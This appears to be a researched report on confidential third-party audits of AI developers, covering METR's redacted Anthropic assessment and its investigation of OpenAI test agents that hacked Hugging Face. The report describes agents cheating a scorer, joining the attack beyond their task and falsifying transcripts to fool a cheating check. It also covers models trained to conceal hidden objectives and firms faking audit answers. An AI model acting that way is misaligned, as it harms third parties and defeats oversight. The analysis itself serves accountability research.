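METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It said that this table and its notes elsewhere in the text covered every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers can see roughly where evidence is missing and which conclusions that evidence supported. However, METR found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic had asked it to remove.

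According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, which are anything that could stop research from accelerating further even as AI improves, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. In his summary, METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Without the analysis, readers cannot judge how thoroughly METR looked, or how much weight to give this finding. They can check the finding on past progress at least partly against released models, but they have no similar check on the bottlenecks.

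METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. If the evidence were a single number, an honest auditor could report what it implied. Because the evidence is ambiguous, other experts might offer an interpretation that neither METR nor Anthropic had considered, but only if they can see it.

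Some indirect evidence suggests that the private data was persuasive. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and an auditor's report is more convincing if the auditor changed its mind after seeing the files. Cotra, who works at METR, went further than the assessment's headline after reading it, concluding that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold its own safety policy calls "dramatic acceleration".

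In METR's 2025 review, only two redacted details were material to its assessment, but in 2026 most of its best evidence was secret. This is partly because METR had better access in 2026. In 2025 it reviewed an argument that Anthropic had written mainly for publication, so most of the evidence was already in a form the company was willing to release. In 2026 it worked with measurements Anthropic had made for its own use.

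### Anthropic's case for confidentiality

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is that the details could help other developers move faster. This is a commercial reason, but it is also a safety reason for anyone who thinks AI research is already moving too fast. A detailed account of how a company doubled its rate of progress could show its rivals how to do the same, and the audit would then speed up the process it was meant to warn about.

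Anthropic says that evaluators with deep access can close the gap between what it understands about its systems and what outsiders understand. It does not argue that the public should simply trust it. In its October announcement, Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to share evidence with the public as well as "reasoned conclusions", but in the November assessment METR could not share most of the evidence for the conclusions it published.

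Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White called the information highly commercially sensitive and repeated that it could accelerate other developers. White also said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions.

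White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work", and described this as a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The stated reason for the redactions applies less to the committee than to the public, because Members of Parliament do not build AI models. Giving them the evidence would help a competitor only if the committee published or leaked it, or if its advisers used it. Letting the committee read it in confidence could reduce that risk. White mentioned Anthropic's work with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, but did not offer to let the institute check METR's evidence on the committee's behalf.

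Regulators see unredacted audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR has a comparable right to see the evidence for the November assessment. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the U.S. Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Some of the evidence, such as figures on how Anthropic divided its compute in the summer of 2026, might also become publishable once rivals have caught up. A contract could set a date on which each redaction expires unless the company gives the auditor a new reason for it. The delay would make the evidence less useful for urgent decisions, but readers could later find out whether METR had judged it well.

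### How METR keeps secrets

An auditor can get this kind of access only if the company believes the auditor will not leak. METR (2026) assigns information to six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed". At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which company made it, and they refer to it by a codename. The rules mainly guard against careless conversation and leaks from computer systems, but they also limit the damage a dishonest employee could do.

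This secrecy lowers the quality of the audit, because colleagues cannot challenge work they are not allowed to see. In 2025 Anthropic's report first went only to the small team at METR, and the rest of METR's core staff could discuss it only after the two organisations relaxed the restriction. An auditor that must keep evidence from the public can partly compensate by having colleagues who did not do the work look for faults in it, but this is harder when access is strictly limited to the team doing the audit.

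METR increased its spending on security after the two incidents it disclosed in August. An outsider cannot judge whether METR now protects secrets as well as Anthropic does, which gives Anthropic some reason to keep the most sensitive data on its own machines. Under the arrangement announced in October, METR's staff use Anthropic's equipment.

### Whether the October terms applied

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR employee-like access. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that their access to internal tools is roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that the company encourages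 its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

The terms for publication are narrower than those of the November assessment. Anthropic cannot veto a report. It can require METR to redact only information in narrow categories that the two organisations defined in advance, such as customer data, privileged communications with lawyers, and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it does not reveal what they contain.

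Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks. Bank examiners have powers METR lacks, since they work for the government and a bank cannot send them away. But regulators generally keep their findings about individual banks confidential, whereas METR can publish its findings. An auditor who shares an office with the people it assesses may also come to see problems as they do. Anthropic says an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially, but these conditions do not address the effects of working side by side.

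Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as their access, according to EconoTimes. Hugging Face is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, and Anthropic already works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

The November assessment appeared three weeks after this announcement, but it almost certainly did not run under the new terms. METR began the work on August 12, two months before Anthropic announced them. More importantly, METR said that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from the assessment, which is incompatible with a redaction right limited to narrow categories. METR's review of Anthropic's statements on research acceleration, published the same day, contains the same broad wording.

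Anthropic's control over METR's text has varied from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Review of sabotage report, October 2025 | Review before publication, under a nondisclosure agreement | Nothing |
| Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | Approval of its non-public facts; silent exit | Nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted |
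| Review of misalignment section, October 2026 | Redaction of any part; veto | Nothing |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

How much Anthropic removed seems to depend on the subject of the audit, because evidence about how fast a company's research is moving is much more likely to reveal trade secrets than evidence about whether its models misbehave. The breadth of Anthropic's right to redact does not predict how much it removed.

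For the same reason, the October terms might not have made the November assessment much more open. Their effect depends on how the contract defines its categories. Information about model architectures would not obviously include headcount, staff interviews or measurements of how much time AI saves. But in the same announcement, Anthropic gave compute and training information as examples of what it cannot share publicly. If the categories cover these, Anthropic could still redact much of what METR saw, though METR would be free to tell readers which redactions it considered unjustified.

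## OpenAI: an incident investigation and four limited assessments

OpenAI has also shown METR confidential work. In 2025, before releasing gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to learn how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI trained the model as such a user might, and METR reviewed the method. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. In one of the 17, METR asked for clear criteria for when a model's dangerous abilities count as "High". OpenAI answered that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not say what they were.

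When METR wrote about this answer in October 2025, it referred to differences between OpenAI's published paper on the experiments and an earlier draft. OpenAI, which treats unpublished drafts as confidential, asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so, disclosed the edit in a footnote and left its conclusions unchanged. Readers therefore know that the draft and the paper differed in a way relevant to the thresholds but not how, although the removed sentence would probably not have helped a competitor.

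A month later, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) included excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. OpenAI reviews and approves the testers' publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. In the excerpts, confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, the tester's own work and the terms of the contract. One clause ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets, which stay protected for as long as they are trade secrets. If METR's contract had such a clause, METR could restore its missing sentence in 2027.

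### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On July 29, OpenAI agreed to let METR investigate the agents' behaviour, and METR took no payment. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked on OpenAI's premises with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

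The return visits made the investigation much better. At first the team had about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method likely to miss agents that had contributed in less obvious ways. After the team pointed out this gap, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected only because the agent had used a certain message board. The two sets overlapped and together contained about 1,300 transcripts. The team also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

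The two sides had agreed on seven questions. The first six were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. OpenAI added the seventh, whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 26, 2026) answers all seven, though METR calls the answers preliminary. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated exchanged messages, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model, and about 5% of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

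OpenAI had given the agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. An estimated 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken in the way the instructions require. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat the automated scorer, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. They recognised that this was outside their task but joined in anyway. At least 20% of the agents in the data showed clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified actions. The agents were trying to fool a check for cheating that OpenAI was not running.

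The team also tested whether OpenAI had given it most of the relevant data. It picked 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. Parts of many transcripts were missing, so the data covered a little over 90% of what those agents did there.

This was a good check because it compared two sets of records, but OpenAI had supplied both. The team could request data but could not take it directly from OpenAI's systems. If OpenAI had removed the same agents from both sets, the team could not have detected this by comparing them. OpenAI stated formally that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no evidence to the contrary.

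### What the limits left open

The investigators could not run the research model that had carried out most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out the most direct experiments. For example, the team could have given the model only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence of why they did it or what they would do in other settings.

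The team also had far more text than three people could read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access from OpenAI. METR found that these agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. One missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR checked samples by hand but expects that other errors remain.

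GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model's analysis was deliberately misleading. In the Wirecard case, KPMG had to ask whether evidence had reached it independently of the company. METR received its evidence from OpenAI and relied on an OpenAI model to interpret it. A second reading by another developer's model would have reduced this dependence but required OpenAI to let a competitor's product process its transcripts.

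The agreed scope left out more than the redactions did. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. The team did not investigate the unauthorised message boards that OpenAI's agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Redwood Research says the agreed scope covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in the attack, so the team did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its handling of the incident or its plans to prevent another.

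OpenAI published its own report on the same day. It disclosed that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). METR had not seen this report and had no mandate to confirm its contents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* names CrowdStrike, a security company, among the advisers OpenAI engaged to validate key findings. OpenAI's admission is fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent its own failures, but readers have to trust OpenAI and its advisers that there were no worse ones.

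### What OpenAI removed

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms. METR stated on the first page that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The marked redactions include some quantities, such as the agents' budgets, and some context about how OpenAI had trained the research model.

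OpenAI also limited quotations of the agents' raw reasoning. METR had quoted more than 100 passages in a private report to the company, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason, which is plausible because a competitor can train a model to imitate raw reasoning. But a few dozen more short extracts would have been little help in doing so.

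METR also edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. It disclosed that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its substantive claims, but readers cannot tell from a list of redactions what an auditor softened out of caution.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

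A month after the investigation, Cotra used it as an example in arguing for evidence transparency. She considers companies' claims too vague to verify and objects that no company's public claims cover all the important questions. She therefore wants outside investigators to produce new evidence as scientists do, by forming hypotheses about the risk and devising tests for them. Checking the steps of a company's own safety argument would be a smaller part of their work.

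Publishing that evidence would help other companies, which need enough detail to try a safety measure on their own systems. Cotra says people have tried to set up private sharing between companies and found it very difficult. Publication would also let scientists outside the industry help set standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone but would gain less than company employees from moving faster, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed.

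Her third reason is the most relevant to confidential audits. Nobody can tell how well evaluators investigated a company if they report only a verdict. When evaluators have to explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can identify the competent ones, and a company gains less by choosing a friendly one. In Gujarat, re-checks of pollution readings exposed lenient auditors. Cotra hopes that readers can do some of this checking.

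Cotra concedes that investigators cannot be perfectly transparent, because their time is limited and they have to negotiate redactions. METR published a long appendix on the methods of the Hugging Face investigation but not its code or the prompts it gave its analysis agents. Even so, Cotra thinks that a careful reader's interpretation of the report is "about as good as mine".

This is largely true of the main findings. For example, METR found only small, obvious tests of transcript tampering, but it explained that more sophisticated tampering would be harder to detect, so a reader can decide to be less reassured than METR was. METR also described its analysis agents' mistakes, which gives readers a reason to discount some of the findings, even though this could make the investigation look less authoritative.

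This is less true of the examples. Readers see a few passages that METR selected, often with the help of AI agents it describes as unreliable. Unlike Cotra and her colleagues, readers cannot search the other transcripts for counterexamples. They also cannot judge how the team instructed the agents, although METR says that better prompts gave somewhat better results. The prompts would be useful to a sceptic and would probably reveal little about how OpenAI trains its models.

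Evidence transparency also covers only the questions that investigators were allowed to ask. Even if METR had published every transcript, the public would have had no independent account of why OpenAI missed the warning signs. Readers also need to know what the auditor wanted to examine and what the company refused. METR partly met this need by listing its seven questions and the main topics it left out.

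### Four agreements in November

Pressure for wider access grew after the breach. On September 12 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Later that month, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that outsiders had often tested only a model's final version, shortly before release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees.

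On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of the agreed scope, and Transluce published its own terms:

| Assessor | What it will assess | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff |
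| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Models' internals, to help monitor and debug training | Researchers working inside OpenAI with Goodfire's own software |

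METR is allowed to set its own priorities within the one training run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests missed. The two organisations have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's work is the least like a public audit because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work.

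The assessors can publish independently, but under OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* the company can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay can give engineers time to fix a security flaw, but it does more harm if OpenAI releases the model concerned before the public learns of the finding.

Apollo Research plans two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the pilot.

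Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* shows how much a company can restrict an evaluator that nominally controls the report. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends, decides on each request for more access, and can ask for the redaction of any non-public information. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models.

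The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was one of these internal models. If Transluce found a similar danger in another one, it could not tell the public. It will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. The committee can also hear disputes about redactions. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, the unredacted report goes to outside regulators, who can fine the company.

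Other terms make Transluce's work easier to judge. It accepts no payment, and it will report which additional access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected its conclusions.

### What staff may tell an auditor

Apollo may publish a fact it learns from conversations with OpenAI's employees only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the fact is true. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

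Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a safety monitor for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can report the gap, subject to redaction. If it has no access to those logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, the public learns about the refusal but not the engineer's account.

Some rule of this kind is reasonable, because employees can misremember events or repeat rumours, and an attestation makes the company answerable for the fact. But the rule gives OpenAI the most control over facts that exist only in people's memories, which are often the ones an auditor must learn from interviews. A refusal to attest is hard to interpret, because the claim might be false, true but embarrassing, or impossible for anyone to confirm. Asking for an attestation may also expose the source, since a manager could often guess which employee had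 mentioned the fact.

OpenAI also controls who takes part in these conversations. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. That helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, but it does little for an employee who wants to report a problem without managers knowing.

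A list of approved contacts can also affect who is willing to talk. Suppose a company dismissed an employee over how they had shared information with an auditor. Even if the dismissal was justified, colleagues might decide that any contact with the auditor put their jobs at risk. The list could reassure the people on it, since they have clear permission to talk, but it would give everyone else more reason to stay silent. An auditor cannot easily measure this effect, because employees who are afraid to report something look the same as employees who have nothing to report.

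### The dispute over employee-like access

Critics say the November agreements do not fulfil Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said interviews help auditors find their blind spots. None of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee.

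OpenAI argues in its defence that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation. It expects to deepen the relationships over time and to share what it learns with the rest of the industry. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. A gradual start is reasonable when a company first admits outsiders to such systems, but it is harder to reconcile with what Altman promised. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI started voluntarily, but sees it as a retreat from the pledge unless it leads to wider access.

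Apollo's access was in dispute within three weeks of the announcement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterisation of the initial access the company had intended. Chen said talks were continuing and OpenAI was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence them.

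The November announcement had described the first stage as including "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". Access to part of one model's training would be narrower than that, but the word "selected" leaves much of the choice to OpenAI. The Northeastern researchers who audited pymetrics put their contract online, so readers could see what the company had agreed to provide.

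Apollo intends to assess the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control. A single stage of training that created such an incentive would make the claim false, so it matters how many stages Apollo can examine. Suppose there is a 20% chance that one of ten stages created the incentive, and each stage is equally likely to be the one. If Apollo examined one stage and was certain to notice a fault there, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 18%.

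Nightingale similarly concluded, in a memo that Faisal quotes, that the access was insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's scope. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its own standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo could still publish a sound report on one part of one model's training, as long as neither it nor OpenAI presented the result as a finding about OpenAI's models in general.

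## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

OpenAI and Apollo disagree about how much of a model's training Apollo should be able to examine. Many outside evaluators get far less access. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access, where the auditor sees only a model's answers, as typical of most current third-party evaluations. A company that refuses to give more can cite its trade secrets. How much the refusal harms the public depends on what the auditor would have found with more access. Researchers can measure this by planting a problem in a model and giving auditors different means of finding it. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, went furthest, comparing access with the extra queries and computing power an auditor might use instead.

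### The case against black-box audits

The argument for deeper access predates most of the experiments. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, point out that a finite number of queries can reveal a failure but cannot rule failures out. A language model accepts more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors test the ones they think of. Tests for dangerous abilities have the same problem. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that black-box results depend on the techniques the evaluator uses to draw out an ability, so a poor score may only mean that the evaluator used poor techniques.

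With white-box access, an auditor can use gradients, which show how a small change inside a model or its input would alter the output, to search directly for inputs that defeat the safeguards. Some of these inputs look like gibberish that a human tester would almost never type. An auditor who can train the model further can also check whether training on a few harmful examples brings back abilities that the developer tried to remove.

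Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics. With black-box access, the auditor can try many conversations and look for such changes. With white-box access, the auditor can check whether the model's internal numerical values differ at all between conservative and liberal users. If they don't, the model has no information it could use to pander, which is much stronger evidence than many conversations that show no pandering.

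Casper and colleagues also want "outside-the-box" access to training data, code, documentation and the company's own test results, which help an auditor decide where to look. To limit the risk of leaks, they suggest letting auditors run white-box tests on the company's servers without copying the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises. They concede that nobody has worked out how to design such remote access well, because some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. They therefore want a procedure for companies to object to particular requests.

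Google took the opposite view in 2021, telling European lawmakers that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Their paper surveys techniques but does not measure how much more an auditor would find with more access in a typical audit. Three of its 21 authors worked at Apollo.

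### Looking for hidden behaviour

A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues gave some evidence on how much access an auditor needs. They trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to API access did not.

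One failed team is a very small sample, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The experiment also cannot show whether access to the weights or to the training data made the difference. This distinction matters to a company negotiating an audit, because it might agree to provide one and refuse the other.

Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, made the exercise repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

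With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It was a black-box tool that used a second AI model to write many fragments of text for the target model to continue. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone.

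These results are evidence against the idea that seeing inside a model always helps, but they are weaker evidence on whether a company can safely restrict access. The best black-box tools require control over how text enters the model, such as writing the first words of its reply, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was also part of the problem, since it is a small model by current standards. In one case, a white-box tool found internal features related to programming competitions in a model that cheated on programming tests, but the investigator asked the model generic questions about puzzles and coding. A better investigator might have made better use of the same evidence.

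### Trading access for effort

Goyal and colleagues set out to measure how far one resource can replace another. They chose tasks whose right answers they already knew, and trained a small neural network, called a probe, to act as the auditor. They gave the probe fixed amounts of three resources: access to the model, queries, and computing power, measured by the probe's number of adjustable parameters. They then tested it on cases it had not seen in training.

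They repeated this for every combination of the three resources, with 64 runs each, and drew lines connecting combinations that gave equally good audits. If a line connects a combination with much access and few queries to one with little access and many queries, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

The probe's access increased in steps. At the lowest level, it received only the model's answer, then the numerical scores behind the answer, and then the model's hidden layers, starting with the one nearest the output. Hidden layers are the successive stages of calculation between input and output.

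| Task | Systems audited | Queries | Size of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 parameters |
| Detect manipulated answers | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per classifier | 500 to 100,000 parameters |
| Detect lies | Four language models | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 parameters |

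### Fairness gaps: more queries help most

The fairness task resembles an audit of a hiring tool in New York. Each classifier answered yes or no about an imaginary person described by five numbers, one of which indicated the person's group. The probe had to estimate the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes" answers.

Access to the classifier's internals reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's answers, so an auditor can estimate it from the answers alone, and the main limit on accuracy is the number of answers.

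Larger probes also reduced the error, by 0.02 to 0.10, but the design of the experiment may explain much of this. The probe's input grew with the number of queries, yet some of the smallest probes had layers only one or two units wide. A human auditor would subtract one average from the other, which takes almost no computing power.

This kind of audit therefore loses little when a vendor keeps its code secret but supplies thousands of results, as long as those results are real. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, which Cen co-wrote in 2024, called black-box access the minimum for an informative audit, partly because a model's answers faithfully show how it would behave in practice. The answers show this only if the company gives the auditor the same ones it would give anyone else.

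### Fairwashing

*Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "fairwashing", which means promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values such as fairness. The paper describes a hypothetical company that fears an audit and shows the auditor a simple, fair-looking explanation of a complicated, unfair model.

Researchers tested whether a company could make a biased model look fairer by giving an auditor a simplified explanation of it. They trained a model on American census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 0.13. They then searched for a short list of if-then rules that mostly agreed with the model but treated the sexes more equally. The best list gave the same answer as the model for 90.8% of people and had a gap of 0.058. An auditor who checked these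 rules against a sample of real decisions would usually find a match, and might conclude that the model was less biased than it was.

Misleading explanations of individual decisions were even easier to produce. For each of 2,634 women whom the model had classed as low earners, the researchers found rules that gave the same result and showed no unfairness among similar people. The customer in the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case won a right to an explanation of an individual decision. A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), found that misleading explanations made for one group of people also worked for others, and that a company could reuse them to justify a different model's decisions.

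A company can also fake the answers themselves. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a Reuters investigation of Meta's public library of advertisements. Reuters reported that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to search for scam advertisements, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted what it found. The regulators' searches then gave a false impression of how well Meta handled scams in general.

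Very few false answers may be enough. Suppose a rule allows a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups and a model's true gap is 6. If the auditor asks about 200 people from each group, changing one answer moves that group's rate by half a point. The minimum number of changes the company needs is

(true gap − allowed gap) × size of the smaller group = 0.01 × 200 = 2

The company therefore passes by altering two answers out of 400. An auditor could include a few people for whom it already knows the model's real answer, perhaps from querying the public service as an ordinary customer. But with five such people among the 400, the auditor has only about a 2.5% chance of catching at least one of the changes.

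Godinot and colleagues propose making the company commit to answers for a much larger set of people. The auditor then reads some of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that hides from the company which ones were read. The company would therefore have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. In simulations this often roughly doubled the chance of detection, but that chance remained very small when one group made up only 8% of the people. The method suits companies that want to keep their models secret, because the auditor learns no more about the model than in an ordinary black-box audit.

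Even honest answers do not bind the company afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, consider a company that passes an audit and then switches to a model that gives the same answers only for the people the auditor checked. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and the audited model approves 600 from one and 400 from the other, a gap of 0.2. The company could widen the gap by approving the other 400 people in the first group and rejecting the 400 it had approved in the second, 800 changes in all. If the auditor has checked 200 of those 800 people, the gap can still grow by

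(800 − 200) / 1,000 = 0.6

The new gap is 0.8, though none of the answers the auditor saw have changed. This is a worst case, since few companies would want the most unfair model possible, and the ordinary models that Verma and colleagues tested left less room for manipulation than the formula allows. But it shows that passing an audit proves little about a model the company is free to replace.

### Manipulated answers: access is decisive

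In Goyal and colleagues' second task, when the auditor asked about one person, the simulated company sometimes returned the classifier's response for another. It chose a similar person for whom the classifier gave the opposite answer with about the same confidence. The probe had to tell the honest responses from the substituted ones.

The researchers measured the probe's performance by AUROC, the probability that it gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen dishonest response than to a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

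A probe given only the "yes" or "no" answers scored about 0.5, regardless of its number of queries or parameters. Access to the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle layer added almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The layer nearest the input probably helps because it retains details of the input that later layers discard, so the probe can detect that the calculation concerned someone else. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped.

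Adding these gains gives an average of about 0.69 with full access. This is well short of reliable detection, although the average includes probes with as few as one query per classifier. The black-box result also holds only if the auditor has nothing to compare the answers with. A black-box auditor who had the known answers that Godinot and colleagues suggest would have some chance of detecting the fraud.

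The simulated company handed over real internal values from its real model, but for the wrong person. A more careful company could defeat both approaches by keeping a second, fairer model for audits and handing over that model's answers and internal values, which would be consistent with each other. The auditor would also need evidence that the model being tested was the one in use. For this reason, the auditors of pymetrics watched an employee train and release a model. Cryptographic proofs can address the same problem when the model has to stay secret.

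### Lies: one layer gives most of the benefit

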